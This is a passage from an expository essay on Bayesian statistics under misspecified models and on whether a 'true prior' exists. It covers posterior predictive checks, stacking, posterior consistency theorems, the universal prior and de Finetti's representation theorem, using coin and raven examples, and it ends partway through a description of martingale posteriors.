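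Their main tool is the posterior predictive check. The analyst draws a parameter value from the posterior, uses it to simulate a data set as large as the real one, and repeats this many times. If the real data differ from the simulations in some important respect, the model has failed. In the example with two clusters, simulated sets of 100 observations would nearly always have a variance between 0.7 and 1.3, while the real data would have a variance around 5. Checking the average would miss this problem, because the model's mean was fitted to the same data. The analyst therefore has to choose a summary that the model could fail to reproduce.

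Gelman and Shalizi used such checks in a study of income and voting in the United States. Their first model allowed some states to be more Republican than others but gave income the same effect everywhere. Graphs of the survey data against the fitted curves showed that this assumption was wrong. A model with a separate income effect for each state showed that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. The researchers never calculated the probability that either model was true.

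Mark Schervish, who wrote a 1995 textbook on statistical theory, rejects tests of this kind. He thinks people willing to consider models outside the set should enlarge the set and compute a new posterior. Gelman and Shalizi answer that nobody could list every distribution that might be correct. Adding a "none of the above" hypothesis does not help much either, because someone would have to specify how probable the data would be under it, and the posterior can depend heavily on that choice.

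### The subjectivist answer

A subjectivist can reply that a model is a judgement and does not need to be true. Someone who treats observations as exchangeable judges that their order is irrelevant to the forecast, which may be reasonable even if a complicated process produces them. The forecast does not have to describe that process either. A commenter on *Answering two questions, one about Bayesian post-selection inference* points out that someone who knows only that a coin has the same face on both sides should give heads a probability of 1/2.

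The analyst who used a single normal distribution probably never believed that two clusters were impossible. If so, on the subjectivist account, the simple model left out part of the analyst's opinion, and the case was M-complete from the start. Each observation favours a model with the correct two clusters over the best single normal by 1.37 nats on average. Even with a prior probability of 1%, that model would typically overcome the 99 to 1 odds against it after about four observations.

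This is a good answer for people who can name the alternatives they left out, but it doesn't help with alternatives nobody has thought of, which is the M-open case. Analysts who really did rule out two clusters would also be coherent, and Bayes' rule would never change their minds.

Gelman and Hennig think that analysts should explain how a setting in their model serves the purpose of the analysis and, where possible, connect it to evidence that other people can check. Saying that they believe in the setting is not enough. A modelling choice can meet this standard without being true.

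### Cross-validation

The usual way to estimate a forecast's loss without knowing the source is leave-one-out cross-validation. The analyst removes one observation, forecasts it from all the others, records the log loss, and repeats this for every observation. The average is

C = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | all the data except xᵢ)

For the single normal distribution in the example, C would be around 3.42 in a large sample. If the model were true, its expected loss would be only 1.42, so the failure is obvious. Cross-validation can also rank candidates. The lowest expected losses that three models could reach with these data are:

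| Model | Lowest expected log loss |
|---|---|
| One normal, variance fixed at 1 | 3.42 |
| One normal, variance estimated from the data | 2.22 |
| Equal mixture of two normals with variance 1 | 2.05 |

With enough data, cross-validation would put these in the right order, though somebody would have to think of the third model first.

Watanabe proves that the method works on average for large samples even when the model is misspecified. But he also finds that, after allowing for how well the model's best member fits the sample, the cross-validation score tends to be worse in samples where the forecast is better than usual, and vice versa. He proposes a more precise estimate that combines leave-one-out scores from one part of the data with forecasts of the rest.

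Watanabe also tested cross-validation as a way to choose a prior. He simulated 200 data sets, each with 20 points from a quadratic curve with random errors, and fitted each one using a family of priors indexed by a number b. The prior with the lowest average forecasting loss had b = 0.5. The values of b selected using cross-validation averaged 0.75. Those selected by maximising the marginal likelihood, a common alternative that picks the prior under which the observed data had the highest probability in advance, averaged 2.23. The average forecasting error was 0.117 with cross-validation and 0.125 with marginal likelihood, a small difference compared with the variation between data sets.

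The priors in this family are improper unless b is greater than 1.5, so the one that forecast best had infinite total weight and could not have been a set of beliefs or a frequency in any population. The two criteria rank the priors differently because marginal likelihood measures how well the model and prior forecast the whole sample from the beginning, while cross-validation measures how well they forecast one more observation. A prior and model that matched the unknown source would be best on both measures when averaged over Q. Watanabe shows that the two measures can rank other priors differently even with unlimited data.

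### Stacking

Choosing the best candidate can be wasteful if a combination would forecast better. Model averaging does not solve this problem, because outside the M-closed case its weights eventually concentrate on the one candidate nearest in KL divergence. Stacking instead chooses the weights w₁, w₂, … that give the combined forecast the best cross-validation score. Yao and colleagues extended the method from single-number predictions to whole distributions. With log loss, the weights maximise

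(1/n) Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(xᵢ | all the data except xᵢ, model k)

where the weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. If the candidates for the two-cluster data were normal distributions centred on −2, 0 and +2, model averaging would end up with all its weight on the middle one. Stacking would approach weights of ½, 0 and ½, which reproduce the data-generating distribution exactly.

In one of Yao and colleagues' simulations, the data came from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1, and the eight candidate models had means of 1 to 8. Model averaging moved towards the candidate with mean 3, which has an excess loss of 0.08 nats. Stacking combined candidates and forecast better than model averaging except in very small samples. A mixture with 60% weight on mean 3 and 40% on mean 4 has an excess loss of only about 0.01 nats, though no mixture of these candidates can match the true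 distribution exactly.

When the researchers added more copies of the candidate with mean 4, model averaging gave that mean more weight and its forecasts got worse. Equal prior weights on the models depend on how someone lists them, much as a uniform prior on a coin's chance of heads depends on the choice of scale. The extra copies made no real difference to stacking because they added no new forecasts to combine.

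A second simulation used regressions with 15 predictors, all of which affected the outcome. In the M-open version, each candidate model contained only one predictor, and stacking predicted new data best. In the M-closed version, the candidates contained the first predictor, the first two, and so on up to all 15, so the last candidate was the true model. Given enough data, almost every method put all its weight on the true model, but model averaging did not. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the priors on the regression coefficients, and say there is no general way to find a "correct" prior for this purpose.

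They also applied stacking to a survey of 3,020 households in Bangladesh whose wells contained unsafe levels of arsenic. Eight models predicted which households would switch to another well. Most of the weight went to a model with flexible curves for arsenic and distance, but a plain logistic regression received 0.09, which slightly reduced an implausible bend in the flexible model's curve at very short distances. This example has no known true model for comparison, so the case for combining the models depends on how well the combination predicts.

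*A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) shows that stacking has a Bayesian justification in M-complete problems, because it approaches the decision that minimises expected loss under the fuller model as the data accumulate. The proof does not carry over to M-open problems, where convergence has no definition. In those problems, analysts have to rely on past observations being a good guide to future ones.

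### Predictively oriented posteriors

Stacking combines models that the analyst has fitted separately, so it cannot help an analyst whose only model is the single normal distribution with unknown mean. McLatchie and colleagues instead change how the posterior weights the members of one model. They begin with a known result that the ordinary posterior is the distribution Q over θ that minimises

−(1/n) Σ ∫ log p(xᵢ | θ) dQ(θ) + (1/n) D(Q ‖ prior)

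The predictively oriented posterior minimises almost the same expression, with the logarithm outside the integral:

−(1/n) Σ log ∫ p(xᵢ | θ) dQ(θ) + (1/n) D(Q ‖ prior)

Under the first expression, every value of θ has to forecast well by itself. Under the second, only the combined forecast has to do well. The difference is large for the two-cluster data:

| Distribution Q over θ | Average loss of the separate forecasts | Loss of the combined forecast |
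|---|---|---|
| All weight on 0 | 3.42 | 3.42 |
| Half on −2 and half on +2 | 5.42 | 2.05 |

The ordinary posterior therefore moves towards 0, while the predictively oriented one moves towards an even split between −2 and +2. In both cases the influence of the prior fades as n grows.

McLatchie and colleagues prove that if the model contains the data-generating distribution, the new posterior forecasts about as well as the ordinary one in large samples. If some mixture of the model's members forecasts better than every single member, the new posterior eventually forecasts better than the ordinary one. If some mixture is exactly right, the new posterior's forecasts converge to the data-generating distribution. The proofs cover log loss and other proper scoring rules.

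The researchers tested the predictively oriented posterior on a regression in which one coefficient switched at random between −2 and +2 from one observation to the next, though the model assumed it was constant. The posterior represented both values and forecast new data better than a generalised Bayesian posterior based on the same scoring rule, which concentrates around a single value. It also did well when the errors had heavier tails than the model allowed, where no mixture was exactly right.

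These posteriors lack some attractive features of ordinary Bayesian inference. There is no simple rule for updating one when a new observation arrives, and its forecasts are guaranteed to be calibrated in the long run only if some mixture matches the data-generating distribution. The weights also mean something different. An even split between −2 and +2 means that each value best describes about half the data, not that there is doubt about which value is true. It is closer to the insurer's estimate of how claim rates vary among its drivers than to a degree of belief.

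The method can also remain sensitive to priors inside the model. In *Overcoming Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inference of Molecular Signalling Networks*, Li, Kanagawa and colleagues (2026) wanted to infer which proteins in a cell regulate one another. Standard methods use linear models, although the real interactions are highly nonlinear, so they may put nearly all their probability on the wrong network. The predictively oriented method did not work when applied directly, because each network's forecast averaged over regression coefficients that the data had not yet constrained. Li and colleagues therefore developed a leave-one-out version.

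### A target without a true prior

Cross-validation, stacking and predictively oriented posteriors all target the data-generating distribution. They require a real source that will keep producing similar data, but not a true prior over θ, and they can be useful even when every candidate likelihood is wrong. For a coin, the target is the coin's actual chance of heads rather than the true posterior predictive.

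This target is easier to defend, but it is hard to estimate from a small sample. For seven heads in ten flips, leave-one-out cross-validation gives an average loss of 0.706 with the uniform prior and 0.688 with Beta(50,50). The difference of 0.018 has a standard error of about 0.12, so these flips are not enough to determine which prior forecasts the coin better.

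## How far more data makes the choice of prior unimportant

Many Bayesians would reply that the choice of prior matters less as the flips accumulate. If the coin goes on to land heads 700 times in 1,000 flips, the uniform prior gives a forecast of 701/1,002, or 0.700, and Beta(50,50) gives 750/1,100, or 0.682. The two forecasts are now 0.02 apart, down from 0.15 after ten flips. If the coin's chance of heads is 0.7, the expected extra loss from the Beta(50,50) forecast has fallen from 0.068 nats to 0.0008. On this view nobody needs a true prior, because the data eventually outweigh whatever prior people start with.

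The forecast from a Beta(a, b) prior after h heads in n flips is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed frequency:

(a + h) / (a + b + n) = [(a + b) / (a + b + n)] × a/(a + b) + [n / (a + b + n)] × h/n

The weight on the prior mean shrinks towards zero as n grows, but how quickly depends on a + b. The table shows the forecasts if 70% of the flips land heads.

| Prior | 10 flips | 100 flips | 1,000 flips | 10,000 flips |
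|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 0.667 | 0.696 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Beta(50,50) | 0.518 | 0.600 | 0.682 | 0.698 |
| Beta(5000,5000) | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.518 | 0.600 |

If someone's prior was uniform between 0 and 0.6 and zero above that, no number of flips could raise their forecast probability of heads above 0.6. After 700 heads in 1,000 flips, their forecast would be 0.598.

With a finite number of possible outcomes, excluding priors like that one is enough. *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities* (1990) considers people who throw a k-sided die and whose priors all put some minimum weight on every reasonable region of the possible face probabilities. Their posteriors all concentrate near the observed proportions, and the bounds on how closely they do so hold for every possible sequence of throws.

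### The total cost of a wrong prior

A simple inequality limits how much a forecaster can lose by starting with the wrong prior. Suppose the forecaster has a list of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability ν(x) to any sequence of observations x = x₁…xₙ, and gives each hypothesis a prior weight w_ν. The forecaster's own probability for the sequence is the weighted sum

ξ(x) = Σ w_ν ν(x)

If the data-generating distribution μ is on the list with weight w, this sum includes the term w μ(x), and none of the other terms is negative. So ξ(x) ≥ w μ(x), and taking logarithms gives

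−ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln μ(x) + ln(1/w)

The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the forecasts for each observation given the earlier ones, so −ln ξ(x) is the forecaster's total log loss. On any sequence, it therefore exceeds the total loss of someone who knew μ by at most ln(1/w). Averaging over sequences from μ gives

Σₜ E D( μ(· | x₁…xₜ₋₁) ‖ ξ(· | x₁…xₜ₋₁) ) ≤ ln(1/w)

For w = 1/1000, the limit is 6.9 nats, however many observations there are. Since no term in the sum is negative, the expected extra loss can exceed 0.1 nats on at most 69 occasions. Reducing w to one in a million raises the limit only to 13.8 nats. The observations need not be independent, but μ must be on the list, so the bound does not apply when every model is wrong.

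A continuous prior gives any single value of θ a weight of zero, which makes the bound ln(1/w) infinite. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) gives a finite bound for models with d parameters, with a main term of (d/2) ln n after n observations. For a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads and a uniform prior, this bound limits the expected extra loss to about 3.3 nats over 1,000 flips and 6.8 over a million. The total loss keeps growing, but the average per flip goes to zero.

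The choice of prior still affects the total log loss after more data has made the forecasters' next predictions agree, because the total includes the losses from earlier flips. In the sequence with 700 heads, the Beta(50,50) forecaster's log loss over all 1,000 flips is 5.7 nats higher than the uniform forecaster's, whatever the order of the flips. With more flips of a coin whose chance of heads is 0.7, the gap would settle at about 6.5 nats, the logarithm of the ratio of the uniform prior's density to the Beta(50,50) prior's density at 0.7.

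The bound also doesn't guarantee that any particular forecast will be accurate. Suppose someone gives 1% of the prior weight to a chance of heads that is always 0.7, and 99% to a chance that is 0.7 for 1,000 flips and zero afterwards. Both hypotheses give the first 1,000 flips the same probability, so those flips cannot change the odds between them. The forecast probability of heads on flip 1,001 is therefore 0.007. If the chance is in fact always 0.7, the expected extra loss on that flip is 2.9 nats, which is within the limit of ln 100, or 4.6. One more head would rule out the second hypothesis, but there are similar hypotheses for every later flip, and only the prior counts against them.

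### Doob's theorem

In 1949, Joseph Doob proved the first general theorem about posteriors converging to the truth. It applies to independent observations from the same distribution P_θ. *A Bayesian approach to functional regression* (2023) states two conditions for it. Different values of θ must give different distributions, and the probabilities must vary with θ in a measurable way, which is a mild technical requirement. The posterior then concentrates around the true value of θ, except possibly when that value belongs to a set that has probability zero under the prior. The first condition excludes cases like the jar of coins that are each tossed only once.

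The proof treats θ as a draw from the prior and the data as draws from P_θ. An infinite sequence of observations would reveal θ, because each value of θ produces different long-run frequencies. The forecaster updates the posterior mean of any bounded function of θ with each observation. By the martingale convergence theorem, these posterior means converge to the value that the infinite sequence would give, which is the function's true value.

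Doob's argument therefore treats θ as if it had been drawn from the prior, and its conclusion holds with probability one only under that prior. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) repeats the well-known criticism that the theorem applies even when a prior puts all its weight on one point, although the posterior is then wrong for every other value. The theorem also does not identify the values for which its conclusion fails, so, as *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) notes, nobody can use it to check whether a given value is among them. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) shows that the guarantee can fail when the observations are independent but follow different distributions.

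For models with a few parameters, these are minor problems. If two people's posteriors both converge to the true value, they also converge to each other. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) derives this from Doob's theorem.

### Blackwell and Dubins on merging opinions

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that compares forecasts directly and does not require independent observations. Let P and Q be two probability distributions over infinite sequences, and suppose that P gives positive probability to every event to which Q does. Then, with probability one under Q, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to future events, given the observations so far, goes to zero as observations accumulate. If Q generates the data, P's forecasts therefore converge to the true probabilities.

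In *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) call this strong merging. A prior that gives the true hypothesis any positive weight ("a grain of the truth") satisfies the assumption. They contrast strong merging with weak merging, which requires agreement only about the next observation.

The difference matters even for a coin. If its chance of heads is 0.7, the frequency of heads will approach 0.7 with probability one, but the uniform prior gives that exact limit a probability of zero. The theorem therefore does not apply, although the forecasts for the next flip still converge.

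Hutter discusses a similar problem about ravens. One person has a uniform prior on the proportion of ravens that are black. Another gives half the prior weight to the hypothesis that all ravens are black and spreads the rest uniformly. Both observe 1,000 ravens, all black.

| Event | Uniform prior | Half the weight on "all black" |
|---|---|---|
| The next raven is not black | 1 in 1,002 | About 1 in a million |
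| The next 999,000 ravens are all black | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Every future raven is black | 0 | 0.999 |

The two people almost agree about the next raven but strongly disagree about whether all ravens are black. Observing more black ravens would not remove the disagreement in the last row, because a hypothesis with zero prior probability stays at zero whatever the data. Anyone who wants to know whether a general law is true, and not just predict the next observation, needs a prior that gives the law a probability above zero.

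### Posteriors that converge to the wrong answer

The exceptional set in Doob's theorem can be very large when the unknown has infinitely many dimensions, as when someone estimates a whole distribution or curve without assuming its shape. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (Kleijn, 2017) describes two examples by the statistician David Freedman in which the observations are random positive integers from an unknown distribution.

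In the 1963 example, the prior puts weight on distributions arbitrarily close to the true one, P₀, and on others that approach a wrong distribution, Q. Freedman made the weights shrink so fast as the distributions get closer to P₀ that the posterior eventually concentrates near Q. Critics objected that he needed to know P₀ to construct this prior.

Freedman's 1965 example uses a prior that does not depend on P₀. It puts half its weight on a distribution Q that gives every integer positive probability, and spreads the rest over distributions that each give at least one integer probability zero. Such distributions can be arbitrarily close to any distribution, because the excluded integer can be very rare. If the true distribution gives every integer positive probability, every integer eventually appears in the data, and the posterior probability of each distribution that excludes it falls to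 zero. With a suitable choice of weights, the posterior converges to Q, even though the data do not follow Q. He also proved that the pairs of true distribution and prior for which the posterior converges to the true distribution are, in a topological sense, the exception.

*On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) gives "fairly natural" counterexamples that are harder to dismiss as contrived than these priors. They arise in estimating the centre of a distribution of unknown shape. Even the Dirichlet prior, a standard choice for unknown distributions, can give inconsistent estimates if statisticians use it too aggressively.

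Kleijn concludes that Doob's theorem lacks a condition on the prior, not that Bayesian methods are unfit for such problems. Lorraine Schwartz published a suitable condition in 1965. The prior must give positive probability to the set of distributions within any given KL divergence of the true one, however small, and there must be tests that can distinguish the true distribution from those further away. The KL requirement explains what goes wrong in Freedman's second example, because a distribution that rules out an integer the true one allows is at an infinite KL divergence from it, however similar the two are otherwise.

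Statisticians can use Schwartz's condition without knowing the true distribution, by looking for priors that satisfy it at every distribution they consider possible. But the condition has little to do with whether a prior reflects anyone's opinions. The forum post *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* argues that putting all one's background knowledge into a prior does not guarantee that the posterior will converge, and that choosing priors whose posteriors do converge is already a frequentist practice. A subjectivist could reply that people are free to value convergence, but coherence alone does not guarantee it.

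### The universal prior

Ray Solomonoff made the boldest attempt to find one prior for everything in 1964. His idea was to include every hypothesis that a computer could express and to give simpler ones more weight. Hutter defines the complexity K(ν) of a hypothesis as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The universal prior is then

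w_ν = 2^(−K(ν))

so every additional bit halves the weight. One gets nearly the same forecasts by feeding the machine random bits as its program and asking how likely its output is to begin with the observed data.

Substituting this weight into the ln(1/w) bound gives a total expected extra loss of at most K(μ) ln 2. The bound requires only that some computable distribution generated the data. Hutter also shows that the universal forecaster's loss exceeds that of any computable Bayesian forecaster by at most a constant, whatever the true distribution. Priors that depend on a choice of scale also cause less trouble, because a short program can translate θ into θ², so the weights change by a limited factor.

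But these constants can be large for everyday purposes. If the shortest program for an ordinary Bayesian coin forecaster were 500 bits long, the guarantee would allow the universal prior to lose 347 nats more than that forecaster. If a coin's chance of heads is 0.7, someone who always forecast 0.5 would need about 4,200 flips to lose that much more than someone who always forecast 0.7. The guarantee therefore puts almost no limit on how bad the forecast after ten flips can be.

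The definition also depends on the choice of machine. A program of some fixed length can make one universal machine imitate another, so changing machines alters K by no more than a constant. But for data shorter than that program, Hutter concedes that the predictions "can be arbitrary". Somebody could build a machine on which the simplest continuation of seven heads in ten flips was an endless run of tails. Hutter suggests putting all our scientific knowledge in front of the data, so that the whole sequence is long. Another reply is that forecasters using different machines will disagree only temporarily. Their weights differ by at most a constant factor, so neither rules out anything the other allows, and the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins implies that their forecasts will merge.

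Another difficulty is that no algorithm can compute the universal prior, because none can find the shortest program for every output. The usual reply is that people can approximate it, for example by limiting the time spent searching for short programs. Solomonoff called the universal prior "a kind of 'Gold Standard'" for systems that learn from data.

The appeal to approximation undermines the appeal to merging. An argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that every computable forecaster gives some computable sequence a probability of zero. The sequence is built one bit at a time, by computing the forecast for the next bit and choosing whichever bit the forecast makes less likely. The sequence is computable because the forecaster is, but the forecaster never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half. If it gave the whole sequence any positive probability, it would eventually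 predict the bits with near certainty, so that probability must be zero.

Two computable approximations to the universal prior can fail to learn different sequences. Suppose the data follow a sequence that the first cannot learn but to which the second gives some weight. The second will become nearly certain of each correct bit, while the first will never give it a probability above one half, so their predictions will disagree forever. Requiring all approximations to rule out the same sequences would restore agreement, but it would exclude some computable patterns in advance, which the universal prior was meant to avoid. Supporters therefore have to choose between a prior that nobody can use and usable approximations that need not converge.

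It is hard to see what would make it true that a physical person or machine held an uncomputable prior rather than one of its approximations. This counts against the reply that the approximations are only tools for reporting probabilities that a person really holds.

### Choosing priors for their convergence

Since convergence depends on the prior, one option is to require convergence. Lin (2025), in *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*, observes that subjective and objective Bayesians both impose their rules directly on the prior. He proposes starting with rules for the posterior and working back to the prior. Because Bayes' rule links the two, a requirement on what people should believe after seeing a lot of data restricts what they may believe beforehand.

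His main example is again about ravens. A scientist assumes that either all ravens are black or a counterexample will appear sooner or later. Let p be the prior probability that all are black and pᵢ the probability that the first counterexample is the i-th raven. After n black ravens, the posterior probability that all are black is

p / [1 − (p₁ + … + pₙ)]

Lin requires this to approach 1 as n grows, which happens only if p is positive and p, p₁, p₂ and so on add up to 1. Other Bayesians accept both conditions, but Lin derives them from the value of reaching the truth.

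Lin thinks the approach can also justify a preference for simplicity. Diaconis and Freedman (1998), in *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*, studied priors for an unknown function that may depend on any number of yes-or-no variables. Their prior is a mixture in which the k-th component covers functions of the first k variables. With standard normal components, the estimates converge for every function, while with flat components "inconsistency is the rule". Lin attributes to the same paper a theorem that, for step functions, convergence requires the prior probability of models with 2ᵏ steps to fall faster than 1/k!. He concludes that objective Bayesians, who favour flat priors, cannot justify Ockham's razor here.

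That conclusion may be too strong. According to the paper's abstract, which gives no required rate of decrease, the normal components work as long as infinitely many of them have positive weight. The prior within each model evidently matters as well as the weights on the models.

An obvious objection is that no one lives to see the long run. Lin replies that convergence is a thought experiment about an unusually favourable case, much as philosophers imagine a brain in a vat to test theories of knowledge. If all ravens were black and someone had seen an enormous number of them, that person should be confident that all ravens are black. A prior that prevents this confidence is already defective, even if no one ever collects the data.

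This is a good reason to reject some priors, but it leaves many others. In the raven problem, p could still be 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If the rest of the prior halved with each successive raven, the scientist would need more than 330 black ravens to reach even odds. For the coin, the uniform prior and Beta(50,50) both converge to any chance of heads strictly between 0 and 1, so Lin's requirement permits forecasts of both 0.667 and 0.518 after ten flips. He suggests that one could also require fast convergence, which would exclude more priors. None of the theorems above identifies the right prior for the data in hand. Lin's proposal requires a true hypothesis for the posterior to approach, but it doesn't require a right prior to exist.

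### Hypotheses added later

People usually cannot list the true hypothesis at the start, and Bayes' rule never gives weight to one they left out. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn therefore proposed an "open-minded" Bayesianism, in which people can add hypotheses as they think of them. In one version, people set aside some prior probability for a catch-all hypothesis and take the weight for each new hypothesis from this reserve.

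Sterkenburg and de Heide found that such a person will converge to the truth once somebody has proposed the true hypothesis, provided that only finitely many hypotheses are proposed after it. If new ones keep arriving, convergence can fail, even with the limited reserve.

Suppose a coin is fair, and the hypothesis that says so is already on the list with nearly all of the weight. After 20 flips, someone proposes a new hypothesis that gave those exact flips a probability of 1 and now predicts heads with probability 0.9. Even with a prior weight of only 1/2000, the new hypothesis is favoured by about 500 to 1, because it fits the past flips 2²⁰ times as well as the fair coin does. The forecast probability of heads therefore jumps to almost 0.9. The next few flips may count against the new hypothesis, but somebody can then propose another that fits all the flips so far. Each new hypothesis gets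 a smaller weight from the reserve, but if they arrive at long enough intervals, their better fit to the past flips more than makes up for the smaller weights.

Sterkenburg and de Heide's remedy is to give a new hypothesis no credit for data collected before it was proposed. They set its likelihood for the old data equal to the probability the forecaster had given those data, and keep the limited reserve. The new hypothesis then starts with a small weight, which grows only if it predicts new observations well. With this change, the forecasts for the next observation converge to the true probabilities once the true hypothesis is on the list.

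The remedy has a drawback, since scientists do sometimes count old evidence in favour of a new theory. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit well before Einstein explained it with general relativity. The universal prior handles such cases differently, because it includes every computable hypothesis from the beginning. A hypothesis that just lists the results of 20 random flips needs about 20 extra bits, which reduces its prior weight by a factor of about 2²⁰ and cancels its advantage in fitting them. A short theory that explains the same data keeps its advantage. But nobody can compute these weights exactly, so people have to judge whether a new theory explains the old data or was merely built to fit them.

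## Predictive distributions that start from no prior

Hypotheses added later cause trouble because Bayesians usually start with a list of hypotheses. Some statisticians instead start with forecasts of things that people can observe, such as the next flip of a coin, and derive a prior and a likelihood from the forecasts only if somebody wants them. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (Fortini and Petrone, 2024) describes the method as a form of "Bayesian learning without the prior". This approach might seem to avoid the question of whether the prior is true.

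### A rule with a hidden prior

Suppose a forecaster has never heard of priors and follows Laplace's rule of succession. After h heads in n flips, the rule assigns probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next flip. The forecast is 1/2 for the first flip and 8/12 after seven heads in ten flips.

Multiplying the forecasts for successive flips gives the probability of a whole sequence. For two heads and then a tail, this is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. For a head, a tail and a head, it is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. In general, the denominators are 2, 3, and so on up to n + 1. The heads contribute the numerators 1 to h and the tails contribute 1 to n − h, whatever order they come in. So every sequence with h heads has the probability

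P(x₁, …, xₙ) = h! (n − h)! / (n + 1)! = ∫ θ^h (1 − θ)^(n−h) dθ

The integral from 0 to 1 is the probability that someone with a uniform prior on θ assigns to the same sequence. The forecaster who never mentions a prior agrees with this person about every finite sequence of flips, so no bet or score could distinguish them.

### De Finetti's representation theorem

Laplace's rule has a hidden prior because it makes the flips exchangeable, meaning that the order of the results does not affect their joint probability. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that any rule with this property has a hidden prior. *De Finetti's theorem and related results for infinite weighted exchangeable sequences* (2023) traces the theorem to 1929, though the best-known source for it is de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937).

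The theorem concerns an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s with a joint distribution P. The sequence is exchangeable if and only if there is a probability distribution Q on the interval from 0 to 1 such that, for every n and every x₁, …, xₙ containing h ones,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θ^h (1 − θ)^(n−h) dQ(θ)

Only one Q satisfies this equation for a given P. Under P, the proportion of ones converges with probability 1, and Q is the distribution of its limit. A person's prior for θ is therefore their forecast of the long-run proportion of ones.

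It has to be possible to extend the sequence indefinitely, as *Unknown Quantum States and Operations, a Bayesian View* emphasises. Suppose someone draws both balls from an urn that holds one white and one black. White-black and black-white each have probability 1/2, so the order does not matter. But no Q can give these probabilities, because the zero probability of two whites would require Q to put all its weight on θ = 0, while the zero probability of two blacks would require all the weight on θ = 1.

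Some reasonable-looking forecasting rules are not exchangeable. Fortini and Petrone give two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for exchangeability. The forecast may depend on how often each result has occurred but not on the order, and swapping the next two results must not change their joint probability. For example, a rule could forecast heads with probability (h² + 1)/(h² + t² + 2), where h and t are the numbers of heads and tails so far. This rule meets the first condition but fails the second. After one head, it gives a probability of 1/9 to a head followed by a tail and 1/6 to a tail followed by a head. No prior over θ, combined with independent flips, could produce these forecasts.

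Judgements about forecasts can also narrow down the prior. Fortini and Petrone cite a result by Persi Diaconis and Donald Ylvisaker about exchangeable forecasts that respond to the data. If the forecast is always a linear function of the observed frequency, the prior must be a Beta distribution. People can therefore justify using the Beta family without thinking about θ, but the result does not determine which member to use, since both 0.667 and 0.518 come from linear rules.

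### Whether the theorem shows that parameters and priors exist

De Finetti thought people should assign probabilities only to observable events. *Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2021) reports that he regarded the parameter θ as "metaphysical". In his view, θ and its prior belong to the mathematical representation, and his representation theorem explains why people can use them without believing in them. *Quantum and Classical Bayesian Agents* (2021) says that someone who judges a situation exchangeable may act "as if" it had unknown parameters with a prior. *Quantum Foundations in the Light of Quantum Information* likewise credits the theorem with removing the "unsatisfactory concept of an unknown probability".

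Fortini and Petrone illustrate this reading with draws from an urn whose mixture of colours is unknown. The forecasts are the same as if the mixture had first been picked at random from a prior, although it is actually fixed. Exchangeability describes how a person uses information about the urn, not how the draws come about. They add that the usual wording, in which the data are independent draws from a distribution F and F comes from a prior, can misleadingly suggest that a true F exists.

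Watanabe draws the opposite conclusion from the same theorem. His unknown source consists of a distribution q for the observations and a distribution Q over the possible forms of q. He calls it "a mathematical contradiction" to accept a model and a prior for exchangeable data while rejecting q and Q.

There would be a contradiction, but it proves less than Watanabe suggests. The theorem gives one Q for one joint distribution. If that joint distribution comes from a person's own model and prior, Q is that prior, which the person already knows. Q can be unknown, and possibly different from the prior, only if the data follow a second joint distribution. The theorem cannot show that this second distribution exists. If q and Q are only concepts in someone's mind, as Watanabe allows, his disagreement with de Finetti is mostly about words.

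The two readings can also be compared by what data would reveal. Orbanz and Roy (2013), in *Bayesian Models of Graphs, Arrays and Other Exchangeable Random Structures*, state the law of large numbers for exchangeable sequences, by which the observed frequencies converge to q. *Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Uncertainty* emphasises that this limit is not the overall expected value. For example, if a coin's frequency of heads settles at 0.6, then q gives heads a probability of 0.6, even though someone with a uniform prior would have expected half of the flips to land heads before seeing any.

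One infinite sequence therefore reveals q but not Q, just as learning that a coin's chance of heads was 0.6 did not show which mint had made it. Wei and Nguyen (2020), in *Convergence of de Finetti's mixing measure in latent structure models*, explain that to estimate Q, the number of sequences must grow without limit, although each can stay short. They cite a result that if a mint makes k kinds of coin, 2k − 1 flips of each coin are enough to identify the kinds and their proportions, given enough coins. More flips per coin don't make up for having too few coins. For example, if a mint makes two kinds of coin in equal numbers, a sample of 100 coins gives the proportion with a standard error of 0.05, even if each coin is flipped a million times.

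For the coin found in the street, de Finetti's view of the prior is the more convincing one, because no sequence of tosses could show that a forecaster's Q was wrong unless Q had ruled out the frequency that the coin reached. His view of the parameter is harder to accept. The gravitational constant, for example, affects forecasts about pendulums, planets and tides, so it would be awkward to define it as the limit of any one sequence of observations. But someone can believe that a parameter is real without believing that it has a true prior.

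### Martingale posteriors

Fong and colleagues developed a way to get from forecasts to a posterior without writing down a prior. They start from the idea that people are uncertain about a parameter because some observations are missing. Someone who had seen every flip that a coin would ever make would know its long-run frequency exactly. The method fills in the missing flips by simulation:

1. Start with the real data, here seven heads and three tails, and forecast the next flip.
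2. Draw a result at random from that forecast, add it to the data and update the forecast. Repeat this until the data set is very long.
3. Compute the quantity of interest, here the frequency of heads, from the real and simulated flips together.
4. Return to the ten real flips and repeat the whole process many times.

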